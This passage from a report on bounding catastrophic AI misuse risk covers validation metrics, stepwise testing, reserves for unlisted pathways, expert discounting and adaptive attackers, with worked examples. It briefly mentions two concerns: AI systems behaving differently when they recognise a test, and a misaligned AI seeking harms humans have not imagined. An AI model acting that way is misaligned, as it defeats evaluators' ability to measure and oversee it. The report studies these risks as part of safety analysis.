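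Correcting predictions beyond the data is harder. *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), a set of slides by O'Hagan, illustrates this with a simple machine whose output is supposed to be proportional to the effort put in. In a version with invented numbers, friction makes the true output x − 0.05x² for an effort of x. An engineer measures the output at efforts of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and fits a straight line through zero. Its slope is 0.83, whereas without friction it would be 1. Repeating the measurements makes the engineer more confident in 0.83. At an effort of 10, the line predicts an output of 8.3, but the true output is 5.

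A discrepancy term corrects the predictions between 1 and 4. Beyond 4, the correction fades and the prediction returns towards the straight line, because the usual version assumes that the discrepancy averages zero. The range around the prediction widens, but only as far as the engineer's initial assumption about the size of the discrepancy allows. If the engineer assumed that it rarely exceeds 1, the range at an effort of 10 would not reach down to 5.

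Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied the simple machine in *Learning about physical parameters* (2014). They found that a discrepancy term was enough for good predictions within the range of the data, but that finding the true parameter also required realistic prior information about the discrepancy. Reliable predictions outside that range need such information too. *Representing Model Discrepancy in Bound-to-Bound Data Collaboration* (2019) describes how they used knowledge of the subject to constrain the discrepancy under particular conditions. An engineer knows, for example, that friction can only reduce a machine's output and that an idle machine loses nothing to friction. Analysts have no comparable knowledge of how the error in an AI risk model changes as AI systems become more capable.

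### Weaknesses of the area metric

Ling and Mahadevan (2012), in *Quantitative model validation techniques*, compare several ways of measuring error and criticise the area metric for having no clear threshold for rejecting a model. The missing threshold matters less when the aim is to widen a bound, because the analyst can compare the widened bound with the limit.

The metric can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a prediction was too high or too low. The wind-tunnel simulation predicted temperatures that were too high in every test, yet the method moves both edges of the p-box by the same amount. An AI risk model that overestimated every test result would likewise get a higher upper bound.

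Ling and Mahadevan point out that a pooled version of the metric does respond to a consistent bias. For each measurement, the analyst calculates the probability the model gave to a value that low or lower. If the model is right, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the measurements are consistently lower than predicted, the probabilities cluster below 0.5. Pooling also lets an analyst combine single measurements from many conditions, but it doesn't work for a model that predicts one number instead of a distribution.

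With little data, the metric includes chance variation as well as any model error. PyUncertainNumber's *VV&UQ framework*, a software guide, draws five random values from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and compares them with that same curve. The area between the two is 0.33, although the prediction is perfect. Errors in the measuring instruments are also counted as model error.

Chance matters less when two models are tested against the same large data set. Kersting and Kohler compared two computer models of a suspension system, similar to an aircraft's landing gear, with the results of drop tests. The area metric was 0.00084 for one and 0.00152 for the other, so the first was clearly closer to the data. If two AI risk models both predicted something that happens often, such as losses from ordinary cybercrime, analysts could compare them in the same way.

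### Widening with distance

Chen and Ferson (2026), in *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation Under Limited Data*, use the area metric to widen predictions for cases further from the training data. They measure how far each new case is from the centre of the training data, allowing for how much each input normally varies. From a subset of the data, they estimate a range of likely errors at each distance. They use the middle of this range for cases within the training data and the top for cases outside it. The p-box encloses every distribution whose area-metric distance from the original prediction is at most that error. This is similar to the relative-entropy method in the previous section, except that the limit on how far a distribution can be from the original prediction is estimated from data.

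The method was tested on eight standard datasets, with predictions for cases far from the training data. When a neural network estimated only randomness, its ranges contained 15% to 86% of the true values, depending on the dataset. When a network also allowed for uncertainty in its own parameters, its ranges contained 89% to 100%. The new p-boxes contained essentially all of the true values.

Some of those p-boxes, however, were too wide to be useful. Chen and Ferson divided the width of each box by the range covering the middle 90% of the data. For distant cases, this ratio averaged 1.2 in a dataset on yachts, 13 in one on concrete, and 242 in one on ship propulsion. A box 242 times as wide as that range would contain the true value almost regardless of what the method had learned.

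Chen and Ferson could also check their distant predictions because they already had the true values. Their measure of distance uses only the inputs in the dataset, so an AI system might be close to earlier ones on every benchmark and still differ in a way that nobody recorded.

### What happens with yes-or-no outcomes

Most steps in an AI risk model either happen or don't, which makes the area metric very simple. If the risk model gives an event probability p and it happens in a fraction f of the trials, the two cumulative curves differ by the same amount all the way from 0 (it didn't happen) to 1 (it did). The area between them is:

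d = |p − f|

If the risk model gives a range instead, the error is the distance from f to the nearer end, or zero if f is inside the range.

Suppose a risk model predicts how often volunteers with AI help will complete a hacking exercise. Analysts run trials with AI systems at capability levels 1, 2 and 3, and the gaps between the predicted and observed rates are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.13. They want an answer for a future AI system at level 5. A straight line through the gaps reaches 0.198 at that level, and the formula from the wind tunnel gives the margin:

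12.71 × 0.00408 × 2.415 ≈ 0.125

The total is about 0.32, so if the risk model predicts a 40% success rate at level 5, the widened range is 8% to 72%, which is nearly uninformative.

Even that range takes the capability scale for granted. A megapascal means the same at 20 as at 12, but nobody has shown that the step from level 4 to level 5 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. If the analysts had called the same future AI system level 8, the estimated error would have been 0.53. (How fast AI systems move along such a scale is a matter for a later section.)

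Chance could also explain much of the gaps between predicted and observed rates. With 50 volunteers and a true success rate of 30%, a perfect prediction would typically differ from the observed rate by about 0.05. Larger trials would reduce this noise, and trials at more capability levels would shrink the multiplier of 12.71.

Using the result for a rarer event raises a further problem. In the invented example, the probability that the AI system gets an actor past the bottleneck is at most 0.01. Nobody would let volunteers attempt the real task, so the analysts have to take the error from an easier exercise. If they add 0.32, the upper end for this step becomes 0.33 and the upper bound on the annual risk becomes:

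0.05 × 0.33 × 0.02 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁴

This is over three times the limit. But they could also treat the error as a ratio. In the hacking exercise, the upper end rose from 40% to 72%, a factor of 1.8. Raising 0.01 by the same factor gives an annual upper bound of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, and the AI system passes. The same three trials support either calculation, and results from a common event can't show which is right for a rare one.

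The metric can greatly understate a risk model's error when the event being predicted is a catastrophe. Suppose a model gives each AI system an annual catastrophe probability of 10⁻⁵, and 100 systems run for a year without one. The observed rate is zero, so the measured error is 10⁻⁵. But if the true annual risk were one in 1,000 per system, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe that year. The small measured error therefore doesn't show that the model is accurate.

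### Testing an AI risk model in parts

Jackson and colleagues observe that people can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but that the events in a catastrophic AI risk model have not happened. Nobody can show that such a risk model is valid without outcomes, and the purpose of the risk model is to help avoid them. Near misses might be a substitute, but few people have documented them well. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest validating parts of a risk model. In the invented example, the available evidence might look like this:

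| Part of the risk model | Possible evidence | What the evidence may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A capable actor tries | Incident records and threat intelligence | Attempts that nobody noticed or reported |
| The AI system gets the actor past the bottleneck | Uplift trials | Expert, well-funded attackers and the real task |
| Defences fail | Exercises on a cyber range | Differences between the simulated network and real ones |
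| The steps are independent | Exercises that run from start to finish | Rare combinations of events |
| A catastrophe happens | None | |

An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. In one kind of trial, novice hackers try to complete a challenge with unrestricted access to an AI. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the risk model's estimates with the trial results before using those results to update the model. Once analysts have adjusted an estimate to fit a trial, it will match that trial even if it is wrong about everything else. If there is enough data, analysts can use some of it to improve the model and hold back the rest to measure the model's error.

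A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or AI systems can practise attacks. It is closer to real conditions than a benchmark of separate puzzles, and it can include working defences.

Tests of single steps can support fairly small probabilities. If 299 independent attempts to get past a bottleneck all fail, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that the chance of success is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the chance of defences failing is below 2%, 149 independent, unsuccessful attacks are enough. Trials on this scale are expensive but possible, unlike the 300,000 or so system-years needed to test the final bound directly. The conclusions apply only to people, tools and defences like those in the trials.

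To test whether the two steps are independent, the same people would have to attempt both, because separate tests can't show whether those who get past the bottleneck are also better at beating the defences. If only one volunteer in 100 gets past the bottleneck, a trial with 300 people would leave about three to attack the defences. The organisers could instead start everyone beyond the bottleneck, but then most of the attackers would be less skilled than the people who get there on their own.

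Incident records provide evidence about real attackers, but they are incomplete. According to Jackson and colleagues, the records often omit which tools the attackers used, and common databases of software vulnerabilities don't usually record AI's contribution. Estimates of the damage also vary widely between sources, which makes it hard to test a risk model on past years. As AI becomes a normal part of attackers' work, fewer attacks without AI will be available for comparison. Trials with volunteers may then be the only way to measure the difference AI makes.

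Analysts can also check a risk model for internal consistency. Jackson and colleagues suggest varying each input to see whether the result changes, and checking whether the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the numbers. These checks help show which inputs need better data. But a model with the wrong structure can still give stable results.

With a limited budget, the choice of test matters. *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest* (Paquette-Rufiange, Prudhomme and Laforest, 2023) describes how to choose one when engineers can't reproduce the conditions of interest or can't observe the quantity they want to predict. The test results should depend on the model's parameters in much the same way as the prediction does. For instance, if air resistance strongly affects a prediction about a falling object, it should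 strongly affect the test too.

By the same reasoning, better records of attempts would help the regulator choose between the original risk model and its rival more than another uplift trial would. However, Paquette-Rufiange and colleagues use the model to work out which parameters matter, so their method could miss a test of something the model leaves out.

Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants also worried about evaluation awareness, since an AI system that recognises a test may behave differently than in real use.

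Roy and Oberkampf themselves identify some of the most serious limits on the engineering method. They list kinds of model-form uncertainty that are difficult to identify, including assumptions about whether the environment is hostile, assumptions about damage or misuse, and cases with no data on any closely related system. As an example of the last, they mention predicting the behavior of a whole system from data on its parts. They also accept a reviewer's point that their framework doesn't address cases where the tests measure a different quantity from the one of interest, or where most of the data come from distantly related systems.

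An estimate of AI catastrophe risk from misuse can involve all of these difficulties at once. The attackers are hostile, the trials measure success at exercises instead of catastrophes, and the data cover single steps. Analysts can still use test errors to widen the bounds on the steps they have tested, provided they say which assumptions remain untested. One untested assumption in the invented example is that only one pathway leads to catastrophe.

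## Allowing for pathways that nobody has listed

Neither testing a risk model's steps nor comparing rival structures accounts for a pathway that nobody has listed. An analyst can set aside some probability, called a reserve, in case the model is wrong or incomplete. The size of the reserve depends on how likely the model is to be inadequate and how high the risk would be if it were, and the analyst can't get either number from the model.

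### The reserve formula

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The overall chance has two parts:

total risk = (1 − e) × p + e × q

Here p is the risk model's estimate, e is the chance that the model is inadequate, and q is the chance of catastrophe if it is. The reserve is e × q. If e and q are both one in 1,000, the report's estimate of one in a billion becomes just over one in a million, almost all of it from the reserve. Adding one in a million to a 10% risk would make no practical difference, so the formula matters mainly for very small estimates.

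An adequate risk model doesn't have to be perfect. Ord and colleagues count Newton's mechanics as adequate for many purposes, though not for calculating the orbits of electrons. Every current model of AI risk leaves something out, so if any omission made a model inadequate, e would be close to 1. When p is an upper bound, it makes more sense to call the model inadequate only if the true risk is above p. Then q is the average risk in those cases, and the formula gives an upper bound on the overall probability of catastrophe.

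In the invented example, p is 10⁻⁵ a year and the limit is 10⁻⁴. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the true risk is above p, and that it would then average 1% a year:

0.95 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁴

The total is five times the limit. If the analyst can't rule out that an inadequate risk model would mean certain catastrophe, q is 1, and the AI system meets the limit only if e is at most 9 × 10⁻⁵. The analyst would have to be 99.991% sure of the bound. Other combinations also just meet the limit:

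| Chance that the risk model is inadequate (e) | Highest acceptable annual risk if it is (q) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.019% |
| 10% | 0.09% |
| 5% | 0.18% |
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.009% | 100% |

### Conservative claims about software

Software engineers reached the same formula while assessing safety systems. In the early 1990s, British regulators had to decide how far to trust the software that would protect the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then showed that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, and the regulators accepted that figure. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that anyone reasonably confident that the software met the stricter limit could safely assume it met the looser one.

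Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out when such reasoning is valid. Suppose an expert has a doubt of x about the claim that the probability of failure is at most y. In the worst case consistent with that statement, the probability is exactly y if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The overall probability of failure is then:

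(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

This is the reserve formula with q set to 1. To arrive at an overall probability of one in 1,000, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident in an estimate of one in 10,000. With 99% confidence, the overall probability can't be below 1%, however small y is.

According to the 2011 paper, this is too conservative to be useful before the system has run. Successful use lowers the worst case quickly at first, because a single success rules out software that always fails. If an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.05%, the worst case falls from 1.05% before any use to 0.30% after one successful demand and 0.057% after 50.

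In the invented example, if each year counts as one demand and there is a 5% chance that the bound is wrong, the same method gives a worst case of 5% at the start. The worst case falls to about 0.18% after ten years without a catastrophe and takes about 210 years to reach the limit of 0.01%. Even this slow decline depends on the AI system and the people who might misuse it staying the same throughout.

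The worst case never falls below y, however long the system runs, unless the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults at all. Bishop and colleagues think experts could sometimes support such a claim for a very simple system with a formally verified design. It would be much harder to support for a frontier AI system.

Later research has extended the approach to other kinds of evidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) uses optimization to find the prior belief least favourable to the software among all those that fit what an assessor has said. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) covers cases in which the assessor doesn't know which of two types of failure occurred.

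### Fallback claims

Setting q to 1 is often too pessimistic. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, observe that safety claims for critical systems are sometimes wrong but don't usually seem to be very dangerously wrong. In one example, an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and certain that it fails at most once in 1,000. The overall bound is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the original claim. Lowering the original claim to one in a trillion would barely change this bound.

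They recommend adding fallback claims, which limit the risk if the main claim turns out to be false. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that safety analyses often already contain material for such claims. This material would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see it, and Strigini thinks they are right.

Suppose the developer in the invented example is 95% sure of the bound of 10⁻⁵, and 99% sure that the risk would be at most 10⁻³ even if that bound were wrong. With nothing to limit the risk if both claims fail, the total is:

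0.95 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.05 × 0.99 × 10⁻³ + 0.05 × 0.01 × 1 ≈ 5.6 × 10⁻⁴

About 90% of this comes from the one-in-2,000 chance that both claims are false. To meet the limit, the developer would need to be about 99.92% sure of the fallback.

A good fallback doesn't depend on knowing the pathway. Restricting an AI system to a few closely supervised users, for example, could reduce the risk from many pathways, including some that nobody has thought of. Bishop and colleagues describe a similar precaution in other industries, where operators introduce new systems in small numbers and monitor them closely.

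### Contamination and discounting

A related statistical technique, ε-contamination, gives a chosen distribution a weight of 1 − ε and lets the remaining ε follow any distribution. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) applied it to doubtful prior beliefs. An event with probability p in the chosen distribution then has a probability between (1 − ε)p and (1 − ε)p + ε, as *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021) explains. With ε at 5%, the range in the invented example widens from [2 × 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁵] to [1.9 × 10⁻⁸, 0.05]. The new upper end is again the reserve formula with q equal to 1.

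In evidence theory, the equivalent step is discounting. *Credibility Discounting in the Theory of Approximate Reasoning* (2013) describes a version in which a statement keeps a weight equal to its credibility, and the rest of the weight goes to "anything is possible". *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour* (2008) explains that contamination is a special case of the belief functions used in evidence theory, which is why the two methods agree.

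Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies discounting to expert opinions about AI catastrophe. Lohn writes each opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and admits no ignorance has the triplet [0.2, 0.8, 0]. If an analyst considers the expert 30% reliable, it becomes:

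[0.2 × 0.3, 0.8 × 0.3, 1 − 0.3] = [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]

Belief in catastrophe falls from 0.2 to 0.06, while its Plausibility rises from 0.2 to 0.76, because the expert's unreliability weakens the evidence both for and against catastrophe.

An analyst can easily lose this information when reporting the result. Lohn converts a triplet back into a single probability by dividing the certainty of catastrophe by the sum of the two certainties. This gives 0.2 both before and after discounting, because discounting shrinks both certainties by the same factor, so the single probability includes no allowance for unlisted pathways. The Plausibility is the figure to compare with a limit, although it will exceed any strict limit unless ignorance is tiny.

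Combining expert opinions can also make ignorance shrink too fast. Lohn combines two experts who each have an ignorance of 0.7, and about 0.5 remains. Ten such experts who didn't contradict each other would leave only 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. That would be reasonable if each expert brought independent evidence. But if all ten had read the same papers and overlooked the same pathway, the last nine opinions would add no information about it. For experts who assess the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which keeps ignorance at 0.7 in the two-expert example.

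### Complete outcomes, incomplete pathways

Standard evidence theory assumes that the list of possible answers is complete. Open-world versions of the theory drop that assumption. Lohn's courtroom example can show the difference. Mrs. Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of a murder. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. Assuming that there was only one killer, multiplying the reliabilities gives four cases:

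| Reliable witnesses | Weight | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Only Peacock | 0.20 | Mustard did it |
| Only Scarlett | 0.15 | Plum did it |
| Neither | 0.05 | Nothing in particular |
| Both | 0.60 | A contradiction |

The traditional method, Dempster's rule, discards the 0.60 and scales up the rest, so Belief in Mustard's guilt becomes 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5. Yager's rule moves the 0.60 to ignorance, leaving Belief in Mustard's guilt at 0.20. Philippe Smets's open-world version keeps the 0.60 on the contradiction, as a sign that the true answer may be missing from the list, which here would mean that somebody else is guilty.

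Contradiction is a poor measure of what is missing, however. The witnesses may disagree because one of them is wrong. If both accused Mustard, there would be no contradiction, even if neither had heard of the real killer. Open-world theory lets the analyst give weight to an unlisted answer, but it doesn't provide a reliable way to decide how much.

When setting a limit on the probability of catastrophe, the list of outcomes is complete by definition, since a catastrophe either happens in a given year or doesn't, but the list of pathways may be incomplete. An analyst can complete it formally by adding "any other pathway", which is the purpose of the leak term that the cyber risk models set to zero. The analyst must also make sure that the weight assigned to ignorance covers this entry. Dividing all the weight between the listed pathways and "no catastrophe" would accidentally exclude any unlisted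 pathway.

### How often arguments fail

One way to estimate e is to find out how often similar arguments have been wrong. Ord and colleagues start with retractions of scientific papers. The raw rate in a large biomedical database was about six in 100,000, but according to a statistical model it would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Serious flaws must be more common than that, because many never lead to a retraction.

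Ord and colleagues divide possible failures into errors of theory, model and calculation. Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the answer. Studies of hospitals suggest that 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong, and Ord and colleagues think one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test is an example of a modelling error. Its designers understood the theory but left out a pathway, the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. As a result, the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

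Small chances of error add up over a long argument. An analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator, put the risk that the collider would create a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk.

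The argument was flawed because the analysts had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that people can only exist on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the mistake in 2005, five years after the collider started running. But their new upper bound, one in a trillion per year, was lower than the old one. Many flaws leave the conclusion intact, so the chance of a flaw overstates e if e is the chance that the true risk is above the bound.

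Bishop and colleagues recommend that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly. Such studies would help in estimating both e and q. The reactor and Shuttle estimates discussed earlier suggest that e should be well above one in 1,000 for a new technology. Nobody has a comparable record for AI risk models.

### Counting the types seen once

Incident records can provide a rough estimate of how much a list is missing. The Good–Turing method, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, looks at types that have occurred only once:

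chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ types seen once / total incidents

If 14 types appear exactly once among 200 incidents, the estimate is 14/200, or 7%. This is because someone who had seen all but one of the incidents would find the remaining one's type new in 14 of the 200 possible cases.

The estimate assumes that every incident comes independently from a stable mix of types, and that the records are a fair sample. AI incidents are unlikely to meet these conditions, since new abilities create new kinds of incident and some attackers prefer methods nobody has seen. The result also depends on how analysts define a type. The estimate is low if every cyberattack counts as one type, because few types will then appear only once, but it rises to 100% if analysts count every detail, because all 200 incidents are then unique.

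The imprecise Dirichlet model, which *An Imprecise SHAP* relates to contamination, gives a very different answer from the same data. It sets aside a weight of s/(n + s), where n is the number of observations and s is usually 1 or 2. For 200 incidents, that weight is between 0.5% and 1%, whether 14 types appeared only once or none did.

Even if reliable, the 7% figure is only the chance that the next incident will be of a new type. Most incidents are not catastrophes, so this figure cannot serve as e. If the 200 incidents happened over five years, or 40 a year, about 2.8 a year would be of new types. The example has room for a reserve of about 9 × 10⁻⁵, so the average chance that such an incident is catastrophic would have to be below about one in 31,000. A list of ordinary incidents provides almost no evidence about that chance. Good–Turing is therefore more useful for showing that a list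 is incomplete than for calculating the reserve.

### Searching for scenarios

Analysts can also try to lengthen the list. *Dark Speculation* divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. It proposes to keep moving events out of the last group. An agency writes a detailed scenario and sends it to insurance underwriters, who estimate its probability and the losses it would cause. The agency combines their estimates with evidence from real events, publishes the result, and starts again with a new scenario.

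The US government already does something similar for terrorism insurance. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. These details give underwriters something definite to assess. Having different people write and assess the scenarios also guards against exaggeration, because underwriters can decide that a frightening scenario has almost no chance of happening.

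A search of this kind may reduce the reserve but can't replace it. *Dark Speculation* includes only observed and imagined events in its estimate, and it warns that people who have speculated a lot may become overconfident and underestimate what remains. Writers may favour dramatic scenarios or ones that resemble past events, and a misaligned AI system might choose harmful actions because humans haven't imagined them. The paper therefore suggests keeping some scenarios secret from such systems, although this would make it harder for people to share what they learn.

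The paper recommends having diverse teams list pathways. If the teams work separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many pathways they have all missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. Suppose one team lists 30 pathways, another lists 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's pathways. If its 24 pathways are also 60% of all pathways, there are 40 in total. The teams have listed 36 between them, so about four are missing. People with similar backgrounds tend to think of the same pathways, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The missing four could also carry more risk than the other 36 combined.

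When a search finds a new pathway, the analyst should include its probability in p and reconsider the reserve. Part of the reserve was for pathways like this one, so leaving it unchanged could count the same risk twice. But finding a serious pathway late in a search suggests that there may be others.

### Asking experts

In practice, much of the reserve will come from judgement. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a variation in which language models replace the experts and estimate how much confidence a safety argument deserves. The paper argues that this is reproducible and could be more transparent than asking people. But language models trained on much the same text are likely to miss many of the same pathways, and repeating the procedure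 doesn't correct that.

The paper also recommends that both the developer's staff and outsiders search for defeaters, which are reasons why a safety argument might fail. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that it is real, with repeated rounds of criticism. An expert who has spent a week looking for flaws is better placed to estimate e than one who has only read the finished argument. Estimating q is harder because it requires judging how dangerous the world would be if our best account of it were wrong. Ord and colleagues say "we really have very little idea" what q should be for the Large Hadron Collider.

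### Is the reserve arbitrary?

The main objection to a reserve is that someone has to guess e and q, and those guesses then largely determine the result. In the invented example, the reserve accounts for 98% of the 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ total, so an analyst could spend a year halving p and barely change the total. A regulator who wanted to ban an AI system could choose a large q, and a developer could choose a small one.

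The problem is real, but removing the reserve doesn't solve it. Leaving out e × q sets it to zero, which assumes either that the risk model can't be inadequate or that no catastrophe could happen if it were. Nobody has evidence for either assumption. Experts can nevertheless quote probabilities so small that no one's reasoning is reliable enough to support them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

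*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts. The engineers who warned against launching the Challenger space shuttle, for example, had no large statistical trials to rely on. Declining to estimate a probability doesn't avoid the decision when doing nothing is one of the options.

A reserve for unlisted pathways would not prohibit everything, even though any argument for safety could be wrong. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way in which this could destroy the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. The risks don't cancel out in this way for frontier AI, because people have described plausible ways in which it could cause a catastrophe, and there is usually no equally plausible reason to think that withholding a particular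 system would be as dangerous. Where there is such a reason, for example if the system would help prevent pandemics, the decision should take it into account too.

They also allow for the possibility that their own argument is wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that readers should accept a report's estimate of one in a billion. A 10% chance that the answer is one in a million still raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

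Analysis is still useful when the reserve is large, because good analysis can reduce the reserve. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had three layers. The first was that any black holes would quickly decay. The second was that any that didn't decay would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, which they would have to do for the collider's black holes to be dangerous when natural ones are not. The third was that even stable, neutral black holes would either take longer than the Earth's lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The second and third layers each cover the possibility that the one before fails. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but still wanted more work on the chance that the argument was seriously flawed and the chance of disaster if it was. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the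 collider, and the chance of a serious flaw were one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%.

An AI developer can use the same calculation without claiming to know e or q. In the invented example, the AI system passes only if e × q is below about 9 × 10⁻⁵. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk model is inadequate then has to explain why the annual risk would average less than 0.09% in that case. The explanation might be that few people can use the AI system, or that operators would notice trouble early and could shut it down. Unlike a reserve of zero, these are claims that a regulator can check.

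## Attackers who change their methods in response to defences

A reserve allows for pathways that nobody has listed, but the probabilities of the listed pathways can also become wrong when defences change. An attacker who finds one route blocked may try another, whereas a pump doesn't fail more often because engineers have strengthened the valve next to it. The chance that attackers take a given route therefore depends partly on what defenders do, and an analyst who treats that chance as fixed can greatly overestimate how much a new defence reduces the risk.

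### Two routes

Suppose nine attackers in ten take route 1, where an attempt succeeds with probability 0.001. The rest take route 2, where the probability is 0.05. The average is:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059

Defenders then cut the chance of success on route 1 to 0.0001. If the analyst leaves the shares of attackers as they were, the new average is:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0051

But if everyone who used route 1 moves to route 2, attempts succeed with probability 0.05. That is almost ten times the calculated figure and over eight times the average before the defenders acted.

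Most attackers may have preferred route 1 because each attempt took fewer resources, in which case the defence could still do some good. Suppose an attacker has the resources for either 1,000 attempts by route 1 or 10 by route 2. At first, the expected number of successes is 1 by route 1 and 0.5 by route 2. The defence lowers the figure for route 1 to 0.1, so the attacker switches to route 2. The expected number of successes has therefore halved, but an analyst who ignored the switch would have reported a 90% reduction. A bound on annual risk has to account for the number of attempts by each route as well as the chance that each attempt succeeds.

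Probability bounds analysis can include the switch if the analyst admits to not knowing the shares. Let w be the share of attackers who take route 2, which could be anything from 0 to 1:

probability of success = (1 − w) × 0.0001 + w × 0.05, which lies in [0.0001, 0.05]

The upper end is the chance of success on the easiest route. It was 0.05 before the defenders improved route 1, and further work on route 1 will not lower it. Halving the chance of success on route 2 would halve the upper end.

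If that range is too wide to use, the analyst can look for a break-even share, as with the rival risk models earlier. If the defenders can accept an average success rate of up to 0.01, they need w to stay below about 20%, which is twice its present value. Experts may be able to judge whether more than a fifth of attackers would use route 2 even if they can't predict the exact share.

The bound fails if the risk model omits a third route. If attempts by that route succeed with probability 0.3, the true probability could be six times the upper bound. Someone choosing at random among a hundred routes would rarely pick the missing one, but attackers look for weak points, and they have more reason to look each time defenders close a listed route. The reserve for unlisted routes may therefore need to grow as the risk from listed routes falls.

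### The bioterrorism dispute

Risk analysts have argued at length about whether to assign fixed probabilities to attackers' decisions. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked 28 biological agents by the deaths that terrorists might cause with them. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter in a 2008 National Academies review, describes the 17-stage event tree behind the ranking. At 12 stages the attackers make a decision, such as which target or agent to choose, and at the other five the authorities may detect or stop them. Experts supplied probabilities for all 17. Because these were fixed, the probability that terrorists would choose an agent would have stayed the same even if scientists had discovered that it was far deadlier than anyone thought.

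The National Academies' National Research Council reviewed the assessment and advised DHS not to base decisions on it until DHS had corrected a list of faults. Some were mathematical errors, but the more basic objection was that the analysis should calculate the probability of an adversary's choice rather than take it as an input. The committee also expected any real attack to change every probability in the tree, which would invalidate DHS's method of calculating the risk of repeated attacks.

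DHS (2008) responded to a draft of the review that intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities, so the numbers already reflected an intelligent adversary. It objected that the committee's alternatives amounted to worst-case planning because they assumed that terrorists know which choices will kill the most people. Even the US government can't always predict this after years of sophisticated modelling. DHS said that a realistic calculation would use the consequences terrorists expect, but that the necessary data did not exist.

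Ezell, Bennett (who had managed the DHS assessment) and colleagues defended the approach in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010). They calculated risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times the consequences. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the assessor knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from engineering in this respect.

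Brown and Cox, who had both helped to write the 2008 review, answered with counterexamples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). In one example, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because defenders will be ready for them and the bottom two because they look too difficult. That leaves the middle one, so the attacker's knowledge of the ranking makes it wrong. A less confident attacker might instead copy whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed, in which case any ranking would come true, even a randomly generated one.

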